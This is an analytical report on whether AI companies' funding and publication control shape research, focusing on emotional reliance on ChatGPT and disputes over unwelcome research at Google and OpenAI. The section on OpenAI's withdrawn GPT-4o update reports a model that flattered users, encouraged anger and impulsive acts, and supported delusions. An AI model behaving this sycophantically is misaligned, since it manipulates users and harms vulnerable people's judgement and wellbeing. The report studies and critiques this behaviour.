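The best evidence that funding shapes research questions comes from other industries. A 2018 review by Fabbri and colleagues, *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, found that companies tended to favour research on things they could sell. Some studies in the review used internal company documents, which showed firms promoting topics that supported their legal and political positions. AI companies have similar incentives, but that doesn't prove their funding has had the same effect.

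The evidence on how money affects AI research is mostly indirect. Universities neglected chatbots' influence on behaviour about as much as companies did, probably in part because they lacked data. The Rutgers panel suggests that some academics will study health and emotional support once they can get access to chatbot conversations. A better test of the effect of money would compare the proposals that each funder accepted with those it rejected, but funders seldom publish the rejected ones.

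## How emotional reliance on ChatGPT came to be measured

DeepMind's researchers included emotional reliance in their 2021 list of harms, under a broader entry on overreliance. OpenAI first published a safety test for it in October 2025, almost three years after launching ChatGPT. By then, the company's researchers had studied the problem, users had complained about a flattering new version of ChatGPT, a bereaved family had sued OpenAI, and a regulator had demanded information from it.

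### Two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab

Researchers at OpenAI started tracking emotional use in late 2024. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak to ChatGPT, because they expected speech to encourage more emotional use than typing. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them.

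A language model checked each conversation for five broad signs, such as loneliness or dependence on ChatGPT for emotional support. If it found one, it looked for narrower signs, including whether the user expressed affection or ChatGPT used a pet name. The heaviest voice users showed every sign more often than a random sample of voice users. Still, most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users rarely or never showed most of the signs. About a tenth of them had most of the emotional conversations, and a few showed a particular sign in over half of their conversations.

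These checks detect emotional language, which isn't the same as harm. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a death in the family will seem vulnerable, but may feel better afterwards and ring a friend. The researchers had also validated the checks on only a small set of examples. They followed the heavy users for up to three months and found that most changed little, while small groups became either more or less emotional in their conversations. They couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives caused these changes.

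To learn more about causes, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the 981 people who finished. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice), making nine groups of roughly 109 people.

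The table gives some of the trial's regression coefficients, which estimate how a final score varies with one factor when the others stay the same. "Problematic use" means compulsive use with bad consequences.

| Outcome and scale | Average at first measurement | More time per day | Engaging voice instead of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | 2.22 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0 to 5) | 3.23 | −0.05 | +0.03 (not significant) |
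| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | 1.45 | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | 1.20 | +0.04 | −0.04 |

The coefficients are small, and those for daily time may not reflect an effect of use. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked more. The trial therefore provides better evidence about the effects of voice than about whether heavy use makes people lonely.

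Participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks and also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since every group used ChatGPT. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any increase in the first few days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 61% didn't complete the study. Those who did averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial can't show what happens to someone who confides in a chatbot for hours every night.

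OpenAI held the conversations, and its employees co-wrote both papers. The team publicly registered the trial's main questions in advance, which made it harder to drop an unwelcome result unnoticed. It also published the instructions for its emotional checks, so outsiders can run the checks on conversations from elsewhere.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, a month after the studies came out, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

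OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Anthropic's researchers later found a similar danger in ratings of Claude, because users tended to approve of conversations that might weaken their judgement.

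Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and the company went ahead. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its pre-release checks, so the March studies had no formal role in the decision to release the April model.

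Users were largely responsible for exposing ChatGPT's sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions and destructive ideas, along with criticism from AI experts and former executives. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison recounts that he had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the problem. OpenAI also detected it over the weekend through its own monitoring.

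Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to consider blocking a model's release over problems with its personality. It also admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus. OpenAI had a research group working on emotional reliance, but the people deciding on releases weren't required to consider the group's results.

### Bereaved families and a regulator

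Parents had already begun suing chatbot companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that he had come to confide in ChatGPT and that it had failed to protect him when he discussed suicide.

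The Raines found their son's conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. A family can have evidence that academics struggle to get, and a lawsuit may also force a company to hand over internal documents. One person's history can't show how common a harm is, but a judge or jury doesn't need to know that to decide whether the company is responsible for a particular death.

In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI conceded that its systems hadn't always behaved as intended in sensitive situations. It had found weaknesses in its safeguards in long conversations and was working on them. It also said that GPT-5, released that August, gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o.

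On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to provide information about their chatbots. The companies were Alphabet, Meta, Instagram (which Meta owns), Snap, xAI, Character Technologies and OpenAI. Ortutay (2025) reports in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem* that the agency was concerned about children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions.

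The FTC asked how the companies measured, tested and monitored their chatbots and what they had done to limit use by minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). It also asked how the companies make money from users' interactions, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*. This matters because a company that earns more when people keep talking has less reason to discourage them from doing so.

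The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies had to answer questions the agency chose, and a company that had never measured emotional reliance would have had to say so. The agency decides what to publish, although it can't reveal trade secrets. Its focus on minors gave it less reason to ask about lonely adults.

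Before the lawsuit and the orders, OpenAI had already written in its GPT-5 system card that it was developing better tests for mental and emotional distress. The lawsuit and the orders may have sped up that work.

### How many users show signs of distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated the percentage of ChatGPT users who showed each of three kinds of warning sign. The table converts these percentages to numbers of people by assuming 800 million weekly users, roughly the figure OpenAI was giving at the time.

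| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would overstate the total. News coverage concentrated on the second row, as in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The estimates sound negligible as percentages but alarming as numbers of people. They don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, because a service with 800 million users will include many people who were already ill or suicidal.

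To get these shares, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation and had outside mental health experts review the guides. For emotional reliance, the guide separates healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI then used automated tools to look for these signs in real conversations.

False alarms can inflate counts of problems in Claude conversations, and they matter even more for signs this rare. If one user in 1,000 is unhealthily attached, a tool that wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other people will raise about as many false alarms as there are real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change substantially. It didn't publish the tools' error rates, so outsiders can't work out how far the true share might be from 0.15%.

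More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, but the agreement rates OpenAI published are for judgments of ChatGPT's replies, not estimates of how many users were in distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether each of more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations was desirable, and they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. This is modest, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The disagreement may reflect real differences in clinical opinion about, for instance, how firmly to discourage someone who says they prefer ChatGPT to people.

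OpenAI also reported how much a recent update to GPT-5 had improved the replies. For emotional reliance, it gave three quite different results:

- In OpenAI's automated test, the share of acceptable replies rose from about 51% to 98%, which means that failures fell by about 95%.
- In real conversations, OpenAI estimated that poor replies fell by about 80%.
- Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o.

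The clinicians used an older model for comparison and rated different conversations, so the figures needn't match. Still, the clinicians saw the smallest improvement. OpenAI had used the same guides to train the model and to grade it, so the model may have learned to meet the automated grader's standards better than a psychologist's. The test also used cases that earlier models had handled badly, which made a low starting score likely.

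### What became routine

The automated result comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced the test of emotional reliance. The test presents the model with difficult conversations, and another language model checks whether the replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment. OpenAI ran the test on the August version of GPT-5 only after releasing it to the public. The company said it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models.

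This history shows signs of the "sticking effect", in which early tests shape later ones. OpenAI's guide to emotional reliance builds on the company's March studies and, like them, focuses on the messages between people and ChatGPT. A model could pass the new test by recommending human company every evening to someone who never follows the advice. To find out whether that person sees friends less often, researchers would have to ask them, as researchers did in the MIT trial.

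OpenAI also changed the product by adding reminders to take breaks during long sessions, expanding access to crisis hotlines, and making it possible to move sensitive conversations from other models to a safer one. TechBriefly reports that it introduced parental controls and a system that estimates users' ages and applies stricter safeguards to minors. In October 2025, OpenAI appointed an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Such a council can suggest questions, but OpenAI still decides which ones to study and what to publish.

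OpenAI later developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. The summaries could also help it recognise emotional reliance, because an affectionate message sent every night for a year may be much stronger evidence of reliance than a single one. But so far, OpenAI has used them only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

### The regulator returns with different questions

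Curi (2026) revealed in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents in October 2026. Unlike the 2025 orders, these demands are part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law and could lead to a court case. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Later that month, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC had since demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

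The FTC's interest had widened from chatbots as children's companions to the companies' overall safety record. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* connects the demands with growing public concern about the most advanced models. The reported demands don't single out emotional reliance, though documents on safeguards could still provide evidence about it. A regulator can compel answers that no academic could get, but its priorities can change in a year, so it is poorly suited to studying a harm that may take longer than that to develop.

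### Loneliness and chatbot use

In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. The social media company Pinterest apparently had some part in the project, because the title of Gallup's launch page for the report, *Boston Children's Hospital*, also names it.

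Almost half of the Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. People who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers warn that their survey can't show why.

The link between loneliness and chatbot use has at least three possible explanations. Lonely people may turn to chatbots for company. Time with a chatbot may replace time with friends and make people lonelier. Or something else may cause both. For example, a student who moves to a new city may lose touch with friends and, separately, start using a chatbot to find a doctor and deal with the landlord. A survey at one point in time would find the same link in all three cases.

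Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article for the maker of a wellbeing app, describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. People who used chatbots more for social purposes tended to be lonelier later, and lonelier people tended to use chatbots more later. Loneliness and social chatbot use may each increase the other, but depression that began before the study could also produce both patterns.

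Taking chatbots away from people in a randomized experiment is a better test. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues from Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages, so the team didn't need access to OpenAI's records.

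Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This effect is small. If the groups had otherwise been identical, a random person from the two-week group would have been less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a follow-up survey. The researchers found no significant effect on participants' emotional state or general psychological wellbeing.

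Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the two weeks they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead. If the result holds up, ChatGPT may slightly reduce human contact even among people who have no emotional attachment to it. OpenAI's test of emotional reliance wouldn't detect this, because it assesses ChatGPT's replies, and a good recipe is an acceptable reply.

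There are reasons to be cautious about the result. Participants knew which group they were in, and those in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the others. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, although a reanalysis that accounted for the dropouts gave similar estimates. The researchers also chose a sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found, so the estimate is imprecise.

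The study paid participants $40 a week to stop using AI. It probably excluded the people of most concern, because someone who depended heavily on a chatbot for company might well have refused the offer. Zhao and colleagues found no sign that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day benefited more from stopping, but people who had held an account for longer did benefit more.

### Was the harm noticed late, or overstated?

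There is a strong case that companies acted late. Researchers had described forms of emotional reliance by 2021, yet OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025 without testing for sycophancy or reliance. When it later created a test for reliance, the model already in public use gave acceptable replies only about half the time. The questions were deliberately hard, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer failures, but OpenAI could have written such questions earlier. It explained the delay by saying that it hadn't seen as much deeply personal use a year before. That explanation is less convincing because the company had the conversations and could have looked.

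People who think the harm has been overstated can point to the small average effects in both trials. According to Moen, short experiments have found that a session with a companion chatbot eases loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A frightened public might also push companies to make chatbots colder, which could hurt people who have nobody else to talk to late at night.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts the share of American adult internet users with significant emotional or social uses of AI at 27%, while OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment in 0.15% of its weekly users. Using AI for comfort doesn't make someone dependent on it, so the 27% figure is a poor measure of harm. OpenAI's figure could miss people who have withdrawn from friends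 but never mention it to ChatGPT.

The small average effects are good evidence that chatbots aren't making most users very lonely. They are much weaker evidence about the minority who talk to a chatbot for hours, because the MIT trial included almost nobody like that and the Stanford-led trial probably deterred them. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that experts are particularly concerned about people with a history of mental illness. OpenAI's figures suggest that 1.2 million people were showing signs of attachment. If one in ten of them came to serious harm, that would be 120,000 people, but an average across all users would barely change.

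## Disputes at Google and OpenAI over unwelcome research

Researchers at AI companies usually need their employer's approval to publish. Outsiders rarely hear about a refusal unless someone leaves or leaks a document, as happened at Google in 2020 and at OpenAI in 2025. In 2026 another leak revealed that Google was moving a team that studies its models' risks into the department responsible for lobbying.

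### What "Stochastic Parrots" warned about

In autumn 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and other colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asks whether language models can be too big. It uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together according to how they combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Google had a commercial interest in the subject because its search engine already used a language model.

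The authors chose the question themselves. They ran no new experiments and relied on published research, so they didn't need Google's data.

| Warning | Evidence the authors cited |
|---|---|
| Training uses a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change benefit least | An estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for developing one translation model, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person |
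| A huge dataset can still leave people out | 67% of American Reddit users were men, and at most 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls |
| Crude filters remove minorities' writing | A widely used list of about 400 banned words included terms common on LGBTQ sites |
| Datasets grow too large for anyone to document | Developers were collecting text faster than they could describe it |
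| Readers find meaning and intent in fluent text that has neither | Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as a threat |
| Extremists can produce propaganda cheaply | Researchers got GPT-3 to answer questions in the voice of a conspiracy theorist |
| Work on ever-larger models distracts from research on language understanding | Models had passed a test of reasoning by exploiting superficial cues in the questions |

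Bender, Gebru and colleagues wanted developers to weigh these costs before starting a project and to collect no more data than they could afford to document.

### Google's objections and Gebru's departure

Both sides agree that the paper got internal approval before the authors submitted it to a conference. In November 2020 Google told them to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees.

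Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, which he also made public. He wrote that the authors had allowed one day for a review that should take two weeks, and that they had ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also pointed out that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by the same researchers. Some Google employees replied that the company often approved papers at short notice. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

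Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She told Google that if it didn't meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. She also emailed a group of colleagues to criticise how the company treated women and people from minorities. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing the email to colleagues. Gebru says Google fired her. The emails partly support each account, since she had offered to leave if her conditions weren't met but had not resigned, and Google chose the date.

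More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

Much of this dispute is documented, including in Dean's email, Gebru's message to colleagues and Google's reply to her. The reviewers' comments are not public, so outsiders can't check whether Dean summarised them fairly. The proposal to remove the Google names counts against the explanation that Google was only protecting quality. If the trouble was a few missing references, the obvious remedy was to ask for a revision. Removing the names would not have improved a weak paper, but it would have kept Google from being associated with it, which a company might want whether a paper is bad or merely embarrassing.

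Google couldn't stop publication, because Bender and another author, Angelina McMillan-Major, didn't work there. The conference accepted the paper, and it came out in March 2021 with Gebru listed under her own name and Mitchell under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The dispute gave the paper far more readers than a literature review normally gets.

### The review of "sensitive topics"

On 23 December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a stage of review for papers on "sensitive topics". The report drew on internal documents and interviews with current and former staff. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. Other sensitive topics included the oil industry, China, location data and systems that recommend content. Three employees said the policy began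 in June 2020, several months before the argument over "Stochastic Parrots".

The best evidence concerns a paper on recommendation systems, the software that chooses what to show people on sites such as YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide the real challenges. Reuters found that a draft warned that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, while the published version said they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. Google's researchers were no longer listed as authors, and Reuters couldn't establish why.

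A company can legitimately ask lawyers to read a paper, for example if the paper might expose users' data. But changing "can promote disinformation" to "can promote accurate information" does not seem to correct a scientific error. In February 2021 Google's research managers told staff that they would revise the review procedures by the summer.

### Criticism of the paper, and how its warnings have held up

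In January 2021 the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg published a short criticism of "Stochastic Parrots". He argued that the paper was wrong to focus on the size of models, because most of its complaints concerned data and would apply to a small model trained on the same text. He also objected that it presented one political view of how a model should treat language without acknowledging the alternatives. A researcher might reasonably want a model that reflects how people really write, including their prejudices. His point about size is a good one, but size and data are connected in practice, because developers train larger models on more text, which is harder to check.

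Dean's complaint about the paper's treatment of environmental effects also had some merit. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by Google and Berkeley researchers including Dean, revised the emissions estimate from 284 tonnes to 3.2. Emma Strubell's team, which had produced the original figure, had assumed that Google used ordinary hardware and tried out designs on the full-size model, when Google had used a small one. But this correction appeared after the dispute and depended on information that Google held. If the reviewers had shared it in November 2020, Gebru and her co-authors could have quickly changed the number.

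The broader environmental warning still holds after the correction. Chips and data centres have become more efficient, but developers have trained much larger models. The same Google and Berkeley researchers estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. For Llama 3.1, in 2024, Meta reported 11,390 tonnes before counting the clean energy it buys.

The warning about undocumented data has held up well. In 2023, Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Most companies still disclose little about their training data. The evidence on bias is mixed. OpenAI found that harmful gender stereotypes linked to users' names were rare in ChatGPT's replies, while Hofmann and others showed that models could still judge speakers of African-American English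 more harshly.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues were also right that people would read intentions into fluent text. Their examples mostly concern misleading or hateful text. Some people now feel attached to ChatGPT, which is a more personal form of the same tendency.

The claim about understanding has held up worst. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's next moves changed to match. The model had apparently learned something about the game as well as which moves tend to follow which. In July 2025 language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have improved considerably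 since.

Bender can reply that meaning requires an intention to communicate, or a link to the world outside the text, and that solving a problem demonstrates neither. That is a coherent position about the word "meaning". But the name "stochastic parrot" encouraged readers in 2021 to conclude that larger models would never do much beyond repeating plausible phrases, and that conclusion was badly wrong.

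### The complaint from OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. Four anonymous sources said this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham's in September 2025. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the start of WIRED's article.

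OpenAI had published unsettling research on jobs before. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which OpenAI staff wrote with an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that about 80% of American workers could see language models affect at least a tenth of their tasks. Cunningham had just co-written a large study of what people use ChatGPT for.

In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. WIRED attributed this description to people familiar with the situation, and Cunningham declined to comment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* put the complaint more strongly, saying the team was "pretty much functioning as OpenAI's advocacy arm". Gizmodo also reports that Cunningham went on to METR, the evaluator that later used Claude conversations to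 estimate how much time coding agents save.

WIRED obtained the reply from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote that OpenAI should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. He argued that people expect the company to take responsibility for the outcomes of AI because it puts AI into the world. He denied wanting staff to avoid hard subjects. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that a spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

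Friedlander's answer doesn't settle much, because a team can grow while its managers become more selective about bad news. Kwon's argument is better, because a company that predicts mass unemployment and keeps selling the technology that would cause it does look irresponsible. But a finding can be useful before anyone has a solution. If junior hiring is falling in accountancy, students choosing a course would like to know now. If OpenAI did wait for a remedy before publishing, the problems with no easy remedy would stay hidden longest. Kwon didn't state such a rule in the words quoted, though staff could have understood him that way.

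Chatterji's reporting line adds to the suspicion. Gizmodo, citing WIRED's article, notes that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane is known for handling political crises, first for Bill Clinton and later for companies such as Airbnb. An economist whose manager's job is to defend the company may soften a conclusion without being told to.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had complained publicly in October 2024 that it was hard to publish on everything he cared about because so many people reviewed OpenAI's output. He also accepted that companies need some limits on publication, and said he had helped write OpenAI's. His departure is therefore evidence that review was slow and broad, but much weaker evidence that anyone was hiding unwelcome findings. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a particular paper that OpenAI refused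 to release.

### What OpenAI's economists have published since

OpenAI has published a lot of economic research since the dispute. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether they face automation risk, reorganisation, growth or little disruption. In June the company published a version for the European Union, *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity*. *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (September 2026) describes people using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. All three appeared in the Global Affairs section of OpenAI's website.

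The jobs framework includes some unwelcome news, since it places some occupations in a category at risk of automation. It also rests on the sound argument that AI may be able to do many of a job's tasks without eliminating the job, because customers may want a human being or lower prices may increase demand. But it is a forecast about categories of work, not a measurement of people who have lost their jobs, and OpenAI introduces it under the heading that early evidence shows no "simple displacement pattern".

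OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, comes closer to measuring what happens to workers. In its summary, OpenAI highlights shifting demand, new combinations of skills and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Larger budgets help the people who win those projects, but a copywriter whose clients have stopped posting work would care more about what happened to earnings in copywriting.

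Outside economists studied that question earlier, also using Upwork. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that in the months after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less. Their study and OpenAI's could both be accurate, since the marketplace may have changed since 2023 and some freelancers can lose work while others gain it. Following the same freelancers over several years, including those who left the site, would show how many of those who lost work later gained it.

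According to 杨's *AI会带来失业？* ("Will AI cause unemployment?"), Chatterji said at the European Central Bank's annual forum in 2026 that the mass job losses people had feared had not happened and that software development jobs had not fallen as many had predicted. But total developer employment can hold steady while beginners struggle. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. This doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, but a full account of software jobs would include their finding.

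OpenAI's most useful answer to its critics may be data that outsiders can analyze. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) announced in October that researchers could download figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. An economist can now compare growth in the use of ChatGPT for, say, preparing teaching materials with pay or vacancies in education, and publish the result without asking OpenAI. The company still chose the categories, and the figures cover only consumers, not firms' use of business accounts. They also don't show who lost work, though outsiders can get that from national statistics.

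OpenAI has produced some unflattering findings. Under pressure from a lawsuit and a regulator, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its economists have faced less pressure of this kind, because people who lose jobs to AI have no obvious party to sue.

### How outside economists work with OpenAI

OpenAI runs three programmes for outside economists, according to its list of research collaborators. The three Economists in Residence join the team part-time and lead their own work. One of them, Prasanna Tambe, earlier worked as a paid contractor on OpenAI's study of business customers. Three doctoral students are Visiting Researchers. The third programme, the Economic Research Exchange, supports people who remain at their own universities. Its first cohort has 14 projects and 19 researchers.

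The Exchange's members pursue original projects that protect users' privacy, with help from OpenAI's economists. Several are well known for work unrelated to OpenAI. Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, for example, used Danish records to show that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours so far. Humlum reached that conclusion before joining the Exchange, so the Exchange's support can't have influenced it. OpenAI could still have preferred applicants with reassuring results, but checking that would require the names of the rejected applicants.

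OpenAI's list of collaborators doesn't include the terms on which they get data or publish, and those terms matter more than the number of professors listed. A right to comment on drafts would be harmless, but a right to delay a paper indefinitely would give OpenAI a veto. Anthropic published the four grounds on which it could review its partners' work in its 2026 pilot, and an inconvenient result wasn't one of them.

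### Google moves its responsibility team

In August 2026 Erin Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google was moving about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from DeepMind to global affairs, which runs lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarises her report. The Journal had seen the internal email announcing the move. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that the Journal also drew on discussions on internal message boards.

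The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users, so its findings could be awkward for a company that sells a chatbot. Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and less informed about what the Gemini teams were building. Google refused some requests to join research groups staying in DeepMind. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports a fear that the team would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

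Google says that bringing its responsibility teams closer together will help them shape safety across its models and products. This is plausible, because a team inside DeepMind may have little influence over a product that another division builds. But Google made almost the opposite argument two years earlier, in 2024, when *Building for our AI future* announced that it was moving its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

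Both arguments can be right, since a company may have to choose between access to engineers and consistency across products. The staff's fears are predictions that can be checked. One check is whether the team can still test a model early enough to delay its release, if it could before the move. Another is whether the person who now approves its papers is a scientist or someone who also negotiates with legislators over chatbot laws. If the team publishes as many studies of psychological effects in 2027 as in 2025, and their conclusions are no milder, the critics will have been too pessimistic.

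The transfer took place amid wider changes at DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis had moved from chief executive to chairman in August, after employees pushed back against management and several prominent people left. Nobody has reported that a particular study prompted the reorganisation, so there is little basis for treating it only as a reaction to unwelcome research.

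### The DeepMind Institute

On 16 September 2026, soon after the transfer was due to take effect, Google launched the DeepMind Institute. It publishes essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg is its managing editor and leads it with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026). The three founders write that Google's researchers and outsiders "will not always agree" and will probably change their minds.

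In the DeepMind Institute's first essays, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess 11 policies for handling economic disruption, and Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for deception. The institute describes its essays as conversation starters that shouldn't be read as Google's official view. OpenAI has a similar platform, which it says is for independent voices. Its contributors include two OpenAI employees, Asirvatham and Mokski, who say their essay *The future of the firm* gives their own views and not the company's.

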